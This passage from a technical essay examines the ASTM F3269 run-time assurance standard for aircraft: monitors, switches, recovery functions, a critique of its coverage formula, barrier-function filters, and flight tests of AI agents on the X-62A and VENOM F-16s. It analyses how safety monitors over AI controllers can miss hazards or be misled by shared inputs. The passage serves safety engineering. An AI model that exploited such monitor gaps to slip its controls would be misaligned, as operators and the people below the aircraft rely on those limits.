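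Each reading goes first to the input manager, whose requirements ASTM numbers IM-001 to IM-006. Under IM-002, the input manager must condition all unassured data, which means ensuring that each value is within its permitted range. If a faulty sensor reports 5,000 metres, the input manager can drop the reading, limit it to the highest permitted value or mark it as out of range. Limiting the reading to 500 metres, for example, would still leave it far above the threshold and could start a needless recovery. Dropping it would leave the monitor with an older height.

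IM-003 adds dynamic consistency checking, which compares independently measured quantities using a known model of how they behave. Suppose the sensor reports 104 metres and then, a tenth of a second later, 140. Both values are within range, but the drone would have had to climb at 360 metres per second, and its accelerometers would show no such climb. ASTM's own example is a compass reading outside 0 to 360 degrees, which a simple range check would catch.

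Assured data doesn't need conditioning, but it still needs the consistency check. This is sensible because trusted equipment can fail. The unit that produced false angles on Qantas Flight 72 was certified airliner equipment, and it marked those angles as valid. The original MCAS would also have had trouble meeting IM-003, since it used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time and did not compare the two.

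The input manager sends the checked data to the safety monitor and the recovery function, as IM-004 and IM-005 require. Under IM-006 it must also attach measures of the data's quality, such as accuracy and delay. If the drone is climbing at 4 metres per second and a height reading of 107 metres is accurate to within 3 metres and 0.2 seconds old, the true height could be nearly 111 metres. A monitor without this information might respond too late.

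The safety monitor then decides who should be in control. Its main requirements are:

- SM-002: give the switch exactly one selection at any time.
- SM-003: continuously observe the complex function's output, the output of the switch, the behaviour of the larger system, or a combination of these.
- SM-004: detect behaviour that indicates that the larger system will leave its safe state.
- SM-005: select and activate a suitable recovery function when the system crosses the trigger threshold.
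- SM-006: be able to switch from the complex function to a recovery function, from one recovery function to another, and back to the complex function.
- SM-007: rank the recovery functions when more than one is available.

SM-003 lets the designer choose what the monitor observes. A monitor that observes only the drone's height can be designed without knowledge of the autopilot. Monitoring the autopilot's commands allows a faster reaction, but the monitor then has to predict their effects.

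In January 2021 the revision group was still debating how the autopilot's commands should reach the monitor. In the published edition, they pass through the input manager, which gives the monitor a checked copy. The switch still takes the commands directly from the autopilot, so a corrupted command could reach the motors before the monitor reacts. The designer has to account for that delay.

At 110 metres the monitor selects the recovery function. RS-001 allows the RTA switch to accept this selection only from the monitor. RS-002 and RS-003 require the switch to pass on commands from exactly one source at all times, the selected function, so that the motors never receive mixed commands or none.

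Under RF-001, the recovery function may use only assured data from the input manager. RF-002 requires its output to be ready when it is selected, so a program that takes three seconds to start would already have to be running. It must also send its commands to the switch (RF-004) and keep the output within the predefined bounds (RF-005). In this example, it commands a descent, and the switch passes that command to the motor controllers, which are part of the larger system.

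RF-003 is listed as a requirement, but it is worded as a recommendation that a recovery function "should" inform the monitor when it cannot provide an output. ASTM uses "shall" for mandatory statements and "should" for recommendations. Read literally, RF-003 lets a recovery function fail silently, and the monitor might then select it in an emergency. A separate requirement to detect and handle failures of the trusted parts largely addresses this problem.

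### Several monitors and an arbitrator

The drone might also have one monitor for its attitude (its tilt relative to the horizon) and another for the boundary of its permitted area. If the drone begins to tumble near the boundary, the attitude monitor may recommend a parachute while the boundary monitor recommends flying home. SM-008 requires an arbitrator to settle such conflicts, and SM-009 requires it to evaluate each recommendation and select the appropriate recovery function. In this case, the arbitrator should choose the parachute, because a tumbling drone cannot fly home.

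This part of the standard draws heavily on NASA's EVAA. The revision group placed the arbitrator inside the safety monitor so the switch receives a single clear instruction. Several monitors can also check for the same hazard by different methods and vote, which may make a missed detection less likely.

An arbitrator can choose only among the recoveries that the monitors recommend. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is flying close to the ground and on a collision course with another aircraft. If the traffic monitor recommends a dive into the ground and the terrain monitor recommends a climb into the traffic, the arbitrator has no safe option. As an example of a solution, they give a collision avoidance system that discards any manoeuvre that would hit the ground. Designers can meet SM-008 without doing this, because ASTM requires an arbitrator but does not specify how it should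 decide.

### Requirements for the whole system

Nine further requirements apply to the system as a whole:

| Number | What the designer must do |
|---|---|
| RTAS-001 | Develop the trusted parts to the assurance level that the larger system's specification sets |
| RTAS-002 | Develop all the parts and interfaces in the architecture |
| RTAS-003 | Measure and address delays, from the sensor input to the end of the recovery |
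| RTAS-004 | Prevent harmful jolts when control changes hands |
| RTAS-005 | Determine the system's coverage by ASTM's process |
| RTAS-006 | Ensure that the system operates only within that coverage |
| RTAS-007 | Define bounds that keep the larger system safe |
| RTAS-008 | Define a trigger threshold that leaves enough time for recovery |
| RTAS-009 | Ensure that the system detects and handles failures of the trusted parts |

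These requirements can conflict. Suppose the autopilot is commanding 80 per cent thrust and the recovery function needs 30. An abrupt change could upset the drone, so a gradual one better satisfies RTAS-004. But if the change takes half a second, the drone may climb up to 2 metres further, and RTAS-008 requires the threshold to allow for that. The switch must have exactly one source, so it cannot blend the two commands. The recovery function could instead start from the autopilot's last command and reduce the thrust gradually, if it receives that command through the input manager.

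None of the nine contains a number. ASTM describes "shall" statements as detailed enough to define compliance, for example by giving threshold values and test methods, but here the designer has to supply that detail. Following the standard, the designer writes requirements for the particular system, adds them to the larger system's specification, and then verifies and validates them there. RTAS-008, for example, might become a testable requirement that the monitor select the descent within 0.2 seconds of the drone passing 110 metres.

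This follows from the revision group's aim of basing requirements on performance, and it lets very different designs comply. It also means the authority can learn little about how safe an aircraft is from a statement of compliance with F3269, and has to examine the specification behind that statement.

### Best practices

ASTM also lists nine best practices that are not required for compliance. One is a safety assessment of how serious a failure of the complex function would be. In practice designers cannot skip this step, because the mandatory assurance levels depend on its result. Others are to design and test the complex function properly, include safety margins, and prevent chattering, or rapid switching back and forth. The recovery function should also be able to return the system to normal operation, although ASTM accepts that this is not always possible or desirable.

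An acceptable rate of false alarms is likewise a best practice, not a requirement, so a monitor that constantly interrupts the autopilot could meet every mandatory clause. A drone's autopilot cannot switch such a system off, as F-16 pilots could have, so ASTM's weaker wording is reasonable for uncrewed aircraft. It is harder to defend for the crewed aircraft that the new edition may also cover.

Two of the six design tenets from 2017 have no direct successor among the best practices. One was to keep recovery commands as simple as practicable. The other was to treat repeated recoveries as a possible sign of a faulty complex function. The loss of the simplicity tenet is surprising because the method depends so much on simple trusted parts. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, by Brat and Pai (2023) for NASA, puts simplicity first among the characteristics of a trustworthy system.

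Partitioning, which keeps a fault in one part from spreading to another, is also only a best practice. Brat and Pai would go further and require that nothing that disables the complex function can also disable the monitor or the fallback. They would also require the system to record monitoring data for analysis after the flight. These records would help investigators tell justified recoveries from false ones, which is often difficult to do from published accounts of the F-16's saves.

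### The four scenarios

The trigger threshold and the predefined bounds divide the system's behaviour into regions. The complex function controls the system in the nominal region, which lies within the threshold. A recovery function controls it in the recovery region, which lies between the threshold and the bounds. If the system's behaviour goes beyond the bounds, the run-time assurance system has failed.

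For the drone, the nominal region extends up to 110 metres and the recovery region from there to 120. Suppose that the system takes half a second to respond, during which the drone keeps climbing at the same speed, and that the recovery function then slows the climb by 2 metres per second every second. If the drone passes 110 metres at speed *v*, its greatest height is:

110 + 0.5*v* + *v*²/4 metres

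ASTM describes four scenarios, each of which begins with the complex function in control in the nominal region:

- **Scenario a:** The autopilot climbs to 105 metres and levels off. The drone never crosses the threshold, and the autopilot stays in control.
- **Scenario b:** The drone passes 110 metres at 4 metres per second. The recovery function stops it at 116 and brings it back below 110. The autopilot is no longer commanding a climb, so the monitor returns control to it.
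- **Scenario c:** The drone again stops at 116 metres, but its recovery function can only hover. It stays in the recovery region, safe but unable to resume its delivery. In ASTM's description, the recovery function also keeps control if the complex function's output is still unacceptable.
- **Scenario d:** The drone passes 110 metres at 6 metres per second. The recovery function starts on time and works as designed, but the drone reaches 122 metres. The run-time assurance system has failed.

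In scenario d, the fault is that the threshold is too high. A trigger at 110 metres is early enough only for climbs of up to about 5.4 metres per second. At 6 metres per second, the recovery would have to begin at 108 metres.

ASTM allows thresholds to change during flight, so the monitor could calculate a new one from the current climb speed. It could then intervene at 118 metres if a drone is climbing at 2 metres per second, and at 108 metres if it is climbing at 6. This interferes less with slow climbs, but it makes the threshold depend on another measurement. If the true speed is 6 metres per second and the sensor reports 5.5, the monitor won't intervene until almost 109.7 metres, and the drone will reach 121.7. ASTM warns that changing thresholds may be imprecise and may need an extra safety margin.

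Under the standard, a system leaves the nominal region before it fails, but both can happen within a single time step. If a monitor's threshold is very close to the bound, the system may therefore have already failed when the monitor first detects a problem. To avoid this, ASTM recommends estimating when the system might cross each limit even while everything is normal, as in scenario a.

A drone that reaches 122 metres has failed in this sense even if it lands undamaged. If it hits a crane at 90 metres, it has respected its height limit, and the mistake was to have no bound that accounted for cranes. No monitor can compensate for a missing bound. Under RTAS-007, the designer is responsible for choosing bounds that keep the larger system safe.

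### The coverage formula

A threshold is useful only where the monitor and the recovery function both work. ASTM's process for determining coverage starts with all the conditions in which the larger system is expected to operate. For each recovery function, the designer finds the set of conditions in which there is design-time evidence that it can keep the system safe. For each monitor, the designer finds the set in which there is similar evidence that it can detect misbehaviour. The coverage is then:

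D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

The sign ∪ means "in at least one of these sets", and ∩ means "in both". A condition therefore counts as covered if at least one recovery function and at least one monitor work there. The covered conditions may form separate regions, and an aircraft that flew from one to another would be unprotected in between.

Suppose the delivery drone has two recovery functions and two monitors:

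- A parachute works above 30 metres, the minimum height in the earlier timing example.
- A return-and-land function works at any height but needs satellite positioning.
- An attitude monitor always works.
- A boundary monitor needs satellite positioning.

The drone has at least one working recovery function in every condition except flight below 30 metres without positioning. It always has at least one working monitor, because the attitude monitor works in all conditions. By the formula, the drone therefore has coverage in every condition except that one.

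This result is misleading. If the drone loses positioning at 100 metres, the formula still counts that failure as covered, because the attitude monitor and the parachute both work. But the attitude monitor does not measure the drone's position, so the drone could fly level and steady across the boundary and over a town without any monitor detecting it.

The same problem arises below 30 metres with positioning available. The attitude monitor can detect that the drone is tumbling, but the parachute has no time to open, and a tumbling drone cannot return and land. Considering each hazard separately gives a different picture:

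| Condition | ASTM's formula | Tumbling | Crossing the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30 m, with positioning | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Above 30 m, without positioning | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Below 30 m, with positioning | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Below 30 m, without positioning | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The formula gives coverage in three of the four conditions, but the drone has protection against both hazards in only one. A designer could raise the calculated coverage to all four by adding a function that lands the drone straight down without positioning, even though the boundary monitor would still not work whenever the satellite signal failed.

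The trouble is that the formula combines all the monitors, and all the recovery functions, before comparing them. It never asks whether the monitor and the recovery function that work in a given condition deal with the same danger. The remedy is to compute coverage hazard by hazard. For a hazard *h*, the designer should include only the recovery functions that can counter *h* and the monitors that can detect it:

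D_h = (recovery functions effective against *h*) ∩ (monitors able to detect *h*)

The drone is fully protected only in the intersection of all the sets D_h, where every hazard is covered. This assumes that each monitor acts early enough for the recovery it selects. For example, if the boundary monitor acts 50 metres before the boundary but the recovery needs 100 metres to stop the drone, the drone will cross the boundary.

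A designer could not avoid the problem by reading ASTM's words more strictly. If "misbehaviour" meant every kind of misbehaviour, the attitude monitor would not count where it can detect only tumbling. But neither monitor detects both hazards, so neither would count anywhere, and the drone would have no coverage.

In their paper on the draft, Nagarajan and colleagues used stricter wording than the formula. They wrote that each operating point must have a monitor capable of detecting misbehaviour and "triggering a suitable recovery function", and a recovery function that can keep the larger system safe. The word "suitable" ties the monitor to the recovery. A few lines later, however, they summarised coverage as all the points with at least one monitor and one recovery function available, the looser test in the published formula.

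The rest of the standard offers some protection. SM-004 requires the monitor to detect behaviour that will take the larger system out of its safe state, and SM-005 requires a suitable recovery. If the boundary is one of the drone's predefined bounds, a design that cannot detect a crossing breaks these requirements, whatever its coverage calculation shows. But RTAS-006 limits the drone to its computed coverage, and a designer who relied on the formula would let the drone keep flying without positioning.

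Nagarajan and colleagues suggest dealing with a gap either by developing new monitors and recovery functions or by prohibiting operation there. For the drone, a simple timer could serve as a new monitor. Suppose the drone loses positioning 500 metres inside the boundary, at a height of 100 metres, and can travel at up to 15 metres per second. After 20 seconds it could be 300 metres closer to the boundary. It could travel another 30 metres in the two seconds the parachute takes to work, then drift 160 metres in the wind of the earlier example. The total is 490 metres, so the monitor can wait about 20 seconds for the signal to return before releasing the parachute.

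The timer also deals with a common cause of failure, the loss of the satellite signal, which disables both the boundary monitor and the return-and-land function and may well confuse the autopilot too. Brat and Pai want designers to rule out this kind of dependence, but a coverage calculation shows it only if the designer includes "without positioning" as a separate condition.

### The licensed pilot as an unassured function

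The standard's appendix on ground collision avoidance describes a general system rather than the F-16's. The recovery autopilot may take over from a pilot, a ground operator or an autonomous guidance system.

In the version with a pilot on board, ASTM classes the pilot as the unassured function, despite the pilot's licence. A licence is evidence that someone has learned to fly, but a trained pilot can still lose consciousness in a nine-g turn.

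The FAA VAIL Project's *Ground Collision Avoidance in an RTA architecture* applies the same scheme to software called openGCAS. The complex function is either a human or an autopilot. The safety monitor determines whether the aircraft needs to avoid the ground, the recovery function plans the escape, and the RTA switch, called the "decider", switches between normal control and the escape.

Classing pilots as unassured causes a difficulty when a person is the fallback, because a recovery function must by definition be assured, and ASTM allows a human to perform that role. If a licence does not fully address the ways a pilot can fail, it cannot by itself make the pilot an assured recovery function. The designer would need further evidence about the particular task. Most pilots could demonstrate in a simulator that they can take over from a failed autopilot in clear weather with ten seconds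 to react, but taking over in cloud would be much harder to demonstrate. Nagarajan and colleagues suggested that ASTM's committees on uncrewed aircraft and general aviation consider special guidance for piloted operations.

The F-16's system does not fit the standard neatly either. The pilot can pull harder during a recovery, so the aircraft may respond to two sources at once, which RS-003 forbids. The paddle that cancels a recovery would also conflict with RS-001 if it acted directly on the switch, because only the safety monitor may control the switch. A designer could comply by sending the paddle signal to the monitor instead. The F-16's designers worked long before the standard existed, but a manufacturer of crewed aircraft that wanted a similar override today would have to explain to the authority how it fits the standard.

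### What the designer decides

ASTM expects designers to adapt the architecture to their own systems. They may divide its functions between hardware and software, although integrating hardware with software is outside the standard's scope. The safety assessment and the larger system's specification determine the assurance level, the bounds, the margins and the acceptable rate of false alarms. Designers choose how to rank the recoveries and how the arbitrator decides.

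One of the hardest choices is where the complex function ends. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) discusses machine-learning systems in which ordinary software prepares a trained model's inputs and processes its outputs. For example, a drone might use a camera and a neural network to find a landing site. If its monitor relies on images that unassured software has cropped and resized, an error in that software could mislead both the network and the monitor. The designer would have to either develop the preparation software to the monitor's assurance level or give the monitor the original images, which are harder to interpret.

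F3269 prevents the most careless version of this by requiring the monitor to receive its data through the input manager. But to check whether a cropped image is correct, the input manager may need to be nearly as capable as the software that cropped it. The standard's example checks, such as limits on voltage or a compass reading, suit single numbers much better than images.

Fenn and colleagues also warn that the logic for choosing among several monitors and fallbacks may become complex, especially when it must weigh uncertain information. The delivery drone's arbitrator could follow a short list of rules. But if it had to compare the chance of hitting another aircraft with the chance of landing on a road, it would need estimates of both, and its designer might be tempted to use machine learning to produce them. Because the arbitrator must be assured, this would bring back the problem that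 run-time assurance was meant to avoid. Fenn and colleagues are more hopeful where engineers can specify the decision logic precisely, because it may then be possible to verify even a neural network that carries it out.

The standard assumes a single run-time assurance system, but an aircraft may have several as long as no two control the same output. For example, one could bound the engine controller and another the autopilot. If two systems both commanded the elevator, the designer would have to combine them into one, with a shared switch and an arbitrator.

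## Tests with neural networks and AI pilots

The appendices to the 2021 edition of F3269 include designs in which the complex function is learning software. Nagarajan and colleagues describe three of the standard's examples. Two use learning software, and the third limits a drone based only on its position.

Mike Vukas of the FAA contributed a machine-learning autopilot intended for light aircraft. It keeps learning during flight, so engineers can't test the exact version that will fly later. The draft AI standard from SAE International and EUROCAE does not cover such systems. Run-time assurance can still limit what this one does, because the monitor, switch and fallback stay the same while the autopilot changes. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the monitor selects an assured recovery function. As a second layer of protection, the pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the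 yoke.

In this order, the recovery function can steady the aircraft before the pilot takes control. That should suit a disoriented pilot better than the scheme Hook and colleagues proposed for cheap autopilots, in which the monitor returned control straight to the pilot.

Suresh Kannan of Nodein Autonomy based the second example on an experimental aircraft that had flown for two decades. Its controller uses a model of the aircraft, and a neural network learns how the real aircraft differs from that model. If the model predicts that a control movement will roll the aircraft at 20 degrees a second but it rolls at only 16, the network learns the difference and the controller moves the surfaces further to make up for it.

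A human safety pilot serves as the recovery function in this design, as is usual in flight tests of autonomous vehicles, according to Nagarajan and colleagues. A pilot can notice a strange oscillation that no engineer thought to set a limit for, but may react too slowly if the controller fails suddenly. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* describes more recent flights of an adaptive controller on a modified F-16. The company plans to add online learning to the next version.

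The third example is ALAADy, a German Aerospace Center study of low-altitude cargo flights by drone. EASA's risk assessment for such operations requires less evidence for a drone that stays over empty land than for a certified aircraft. The safety monitor keeps the drone over empty land by ending the flight if it breaches a geofence.

In the standard's terms, the geofence is the trigger threshold and the edge of the populated area is the predefined bound. The gap between them must be at least as long as the distance the drone travels on its way down.

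### Steering a taxiing aircraft by camera

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, applied the 2017 edition of F3269 to a neural network that guides an aircraft on the ground. The work was part of a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, and this estimate guides the steering. The trusted parts of the system must keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it unnecessarily.

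Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional methods:

- The GPS monitor adds up velocity readings. It is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the painted line by detecting edges and patterns. The system uses it when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and also uses it to correct the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up accelerations, starting from the best estimate of the other two. The system uses it only when both are unavailable.

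The inertial monitor comes last because its errors grow fastest. After one minute, a constant velocity error of 0.05 metres per second produces a position error of 3 metres, while a constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces one of 18 metres.

A fourth monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data. The system uses this check to decide when the aircraft can resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

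The fallback's three settings are normal, slow and halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and monitors time to improve their estimates. An aircraft moving at 10 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is heading 5 degrees away from the centreline, it drifts about 2.2 metres sideways while stopping, compared with about half a metre at half the speed.

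The team deliberately trained the network badly to test the architecture. One version learned only from morning images and then had to steer at 16:00, and another learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In the demonstrations, which appear to have been simulations, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report the number of runs, the size of the errors or the rate of unnecessary stops, so the results don't show how reliably the architecture catches a bad network.

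Cofer also asks whether engineers can always define monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. In taxiing they probably can, because the runway's position is known and the aircraft can stop. But the monitoring is weaker when GPS fails, which is when the network is most useful. The vision monitor also relies on a camera, so glare or a dirty lens could cause errors in both the monitor and the network at once.

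### Changing a command as little as possible

A switch replaces the complex function's command entirely, while a filter based on control barrier functions changes the command only as much as safety requires.

The barrier function, *h*, measures how much room the system has left. It is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at the edge. The barrier condition is:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

The designer chooses the positive number α. The margin may shrink, but its maximum rate of decrease is proportional to what remains, so it can approach zero without passing it. At the edge, the condition rules out every command that would reduce *h*.

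At each step, the usual filter compares the desired command, *u*_d, with the commands that meet this condition. It chooses the *u* that solves:

minimise |*u* − *u*_d|², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

If a desired command already meets the condition, the filter passes it through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter finds the nearest command that does. When the command enters the equations of motion linearly, this search is a quadratic program, a problem computers can solve quickly.

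Take the earlier vehicle that approaches a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at *b* = 4 metres per second squared. A suitable *h* is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). If the vehicle accelerates at *u*, this margin changes at a rate of −*v* − *vu*/*b*, so the barrier condition becomes:

*u* ≤ *b*(α*h*/*v* − 1)

With α = 0.5 per second, the limits are:

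| Distance to wall | Margin *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 50 m | 1 m/s² |
| 90 m | 40 m | 0, so the vehicle may coast |
| 70 m | 20 m | −2 m/s², or half braking |
| 50 m | 0 m | −4 m/s², or full braking |

The switching monitor in the earlier example would allow full acceleration until about 54 metres and then brake fully. This filter starts limiting a request for full acceleration at 130 metres, but gradually. Raising α to 5 delays the first intervention to 58 metres and makes the change much sharper.

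*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes simulations of such a filter with a neural network as the complex function. Researchers had trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which software improves its score by trial and error. The aircraft model came from flight-test data on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. In one scenario, the simulated jet headed towards another aircraft and the filter had to command an evasive manoeuvre.

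### Barrier functions on the X-62A

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of a related filter, called Guardrails, on the X-62A at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. As far as the researchers know, nobody had previously used control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. A human pilot flew in these tests, although the X-62A can also fly under AI control.

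Guardrails calculates its margin by simulating a backup manoeuvre, much as Auto GCAS simulates a pull-up. The manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction is shorter. The software finds the smallest margin from any limit along the simulated path and checks that the aircraft can complete the turn. The lower of the two results is *h*.

To use this margin in the usual optimisation, the software would have to calculate how it changes with each of the eight variables that describe the aircraft's motion. That takes too much computing for a model of this size. Guardrails instead blends two commands:

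command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is e^(−β*h*) when *h* is positive and 1 otherwise. The designer chooses β. Suppose the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees a second towards a boundary, and the backup commands 20 degrees a second away from it. When λ is 0.5, the blended command is a roll of 10 degrees a second towards the boundary. When λ is 0.9, it is 14 degrees a second away from the boundary.

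A blend changes commands more than necessary because its weight depends on the aircraft's state, not on the pilot's command. Near a limit, it weakens even a command that would take the aircraft to safety, which an optimising filter would let through. This mattered little in the altitude test, because λ fell quickly when the pilot turned back.

The tests covered 14 planned test points in five flights. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits:

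| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The command stayed within the limits, but the measured g exceeded them slightly |
| 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed between them, with mild bouncing |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned and flew parallel to it |
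| Geofence and altitude floor | Approached both at once with the nose about 5 degrees down | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and stayed within both limits; the pilot then took over |
| Geofence, floor and g limits | Attacked the limits repeatedly, including in a 10-minute run | The geofence and floor held, with slight g overshoots |

In one of the combined tests, the aircraft banked to 75 degrees to stay inside the geofence. A level turn at that angle requires 1/cos 75°, or about 3.9 g, just inside the limit. At 250 metres per second, the turn's radius is about 1.7 kilometres, so an aircraft flying straight at the boundary needs at least that much room, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn.

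Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, although the measured g exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails enforced those limits by capping the command rather than by blending. The researchers' model assumed the aircraft would follow the command without overshooting, but the real controls were more complicated. Under F3269, each overshoot would be a failure if 4 g were a predefined bound, but the aircraft would still have been safe if 4 g were a trigger threshold below a higher structural limit. The researchers suggest adding a margin to the command limit or using a better model.

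The aircraft bounced because Guardrails was designed to leave the pilot some control. As the aircraft neared the floor, the backup pushed it away, which lowered λ and let more of the pilot's command through again. A stronger response would reduce the bouncing but take more control from the pilot. Guardrails also intervened relatively far from the floor, which could become a nuisance in service.

In some tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly. Guardrails did not control the throttle, and its model omitted changes in airspeed. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. The tests illustrate the problem with unstated bounds, since an aircraft can stay above the floor, inside the geofence and within its g limits while becoming too slow to fly the backup turn.

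A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a demanding test, but a neural network could fail in ways a pilot would not, for example by reversing its commands many times a second. The network flew only in simulation, under an optimising filter, and the pilot flew the real aircraft under a blending filter, so neither set of tests can replace a flight with both a neural network and a barrier filter.

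### One source or two?

Guardrails fits the general idea of run-time assurance. Nagarajan and colleagues describe run-time assurance as including bounds on a function's outputs, and Hobbs and Li describe a system that modifies the complex function's output when necessary. But F3269 requires the RTA switch to pass on commands from exactly one selected source, and Guardrails blends commands from two sources.

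A designer could resolve this by treating the whole filter as the recovery function. The switch would pass on the complex function's command while λ was below a small value, such as 0.01, and the filter's output otherwise. The output would then come from one source, even though the filter used the complex function's command as an input. Without the cut-off, the recovery function would always be in control, because λ never quite reaches zero.

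This arrangement isolates the network less completely than a switch does. If a faulty network commands 100 g, a switch can disconnect it, but a blend with λ at 0.9 still lets through 10 g. The input manager would have to limit the command first. With a limit of 4 g, the network would contribute only 0.4 g. The designer would also have to show that the filter keeps the aircraft within bounds for every command the network could issue, whereas an ordinary recovery function can ignore the network.

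An optimising filter could fit the architecture in the same way, but its designer would also have to show that the software always finds an answer in time. In either case, an authority would have to agree that the filter can count as a separate source even though it uses the complex function's command.

### AI agents on the X-62A

AI agents, programs that fly the aircraft in place of a pilot, first flew the X-62A in late 2022. The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes the aircraft's main protection as a system of "safety trips" that engineers proved in the late 1990s. The system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot, the same order of fallbacks as in Vukas's example.

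The Test Pilot School upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 but did not change the safety trips. Bill Gray, its chief test pilot, said every AI test so far had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said engineers could update an agent and fly it again within hours without airworthiness or safety issues.

Restrictions on a flight test add protection beyond run-time assurance. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a proof-of-concept flight in which a neural network flies as a wingman to another aircraft. A human pilot flies the aircraft into and out of the test range. Engineers plan and simulate every scenario in advance, and limit the experiment to part of the aircraft's normal range of speeds and manoeuvres. Run-time assurance prevents collisions,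 and a safety pilot stands ready to take over. The analysis covers only this test, and an operational aircraft would need much more.

The public safety record is encouraging but limited. AI agents flew 21 missions before the first dogfights against human pilots, and the two pilots on board never had to take control, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The dogfights followed in September 2023. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* states that the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but did not need to.

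Even if none of 21 missions had a takeover, the share of missions that need one could still be as high as 13 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The statements also omit the number of safety trips, which would show how often an agent came close to a limit. In separate tests of missile evasion, the crew took control at the normal end of a run or if an agent exceeded safety parameters, according to Aerospace America.

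The flights also revealed faults that simulation had missed. DARPA (2023) reported differences between simulated and live results but no major problems. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the companies that supplied agents, says pilots found the company's AI too aggressive when closing in for a gun attack. They suggested a rule that tied closing speed to distance, and engineers added it to the training. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the early simulations lacked even a rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, and that the developers added one before the live flights.

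In April 2026, an AI agent flying the X-62 VISTA used a live infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put another company's agent on the X-62 and tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) gives no results for those rules, so it is unclear how often they were triggered or whether the aircraft ever exceeded a limit.

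### The VENOM F-16s

The Air Force has also modified a group of standard F-16s under a programme called VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model). Ground tests and simulation began in 2024, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). Pilots flew the first check flights in June 2026, and an AI agent controlled an aircraft in flight in July.

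The pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch, and the modification leaves the F-16's core software unchanged (DARPA, 2026). The modification lets the AI control both the throttle and the flight surfaces (Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*). A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the AI.

The public descriptions mention no automatic safety trips like those on the X-62A. If the aircraft have none, the pilot is both the safety monitor and the recovery function, and has to notice a problem before using the switch. Because the core software is unchanged, Auto GCAS may still work on aircraft that already had it, but neither DARPA nor the Air Force mentions this. The first flights are evidence that an agent can control a converted F-16, but they do not yet provide a safety record.

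### What a monitor can measure

Shield AI's tests had two simple limits for stopping an engagement: a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet from other aircraft. A useful trigger threshold for the separation limit has to depend on closing speed as well as distance, because two fighters approaching head-on at 450 knots each would close the last 1,000 feet in about two-thirds of a second.

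The hazards in these tests differ in how easily an engineer can turn them into limits:

| Hazard | What a monitor could check |
|---|---|
| Overloading the aircraft | Measured g, with a margin for overshoot |
| Leaving the test area | Predicted path after a backup turn |
| Leaving the taxiway | Distance from the centreline and stopping distance |
| Colliding with another aircraft | Separation, closing speed and available escape |
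| Attacking too aggressively | Closing speed for a given distance, once pilots have agreed a rule |
| Misreading an unfamiliar image | Resemblance to the training data, which is only an indirect sign of error |
| Intercepting the wrong aircraft | No limit on the aircraft's own motion; the monitor needs independent identification |
| Making a poor tactical decision | No general limit |

An infrared intercept combines several of these. A monitor can keep the X-62A away from a T-38 if it has its own measurement of the T-38's position, but if it relies on the same infrared track as the AI agent, a bad track can mislead both. The agent could also follow the wrong aircraft at a safe distance without breaking any separation limit.

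DARPA programme manager James Valpiani said "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI. In the tests so far, a pilot on board could intervene when an agent did something no engineer had anticipated. The Air Force expects to field more than a thousand Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which will have no pilot on board.

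## Whether run-time assurance can replace design-time assurance

For an aircraft with no pilot on board, someone has to argue in advance that run-time assurance makes uncertified software safe enough to fly. ASTM describes the method as an alternative to design-time assurance or as something to combine with it. The case for using it as an alternative rests on five premises:

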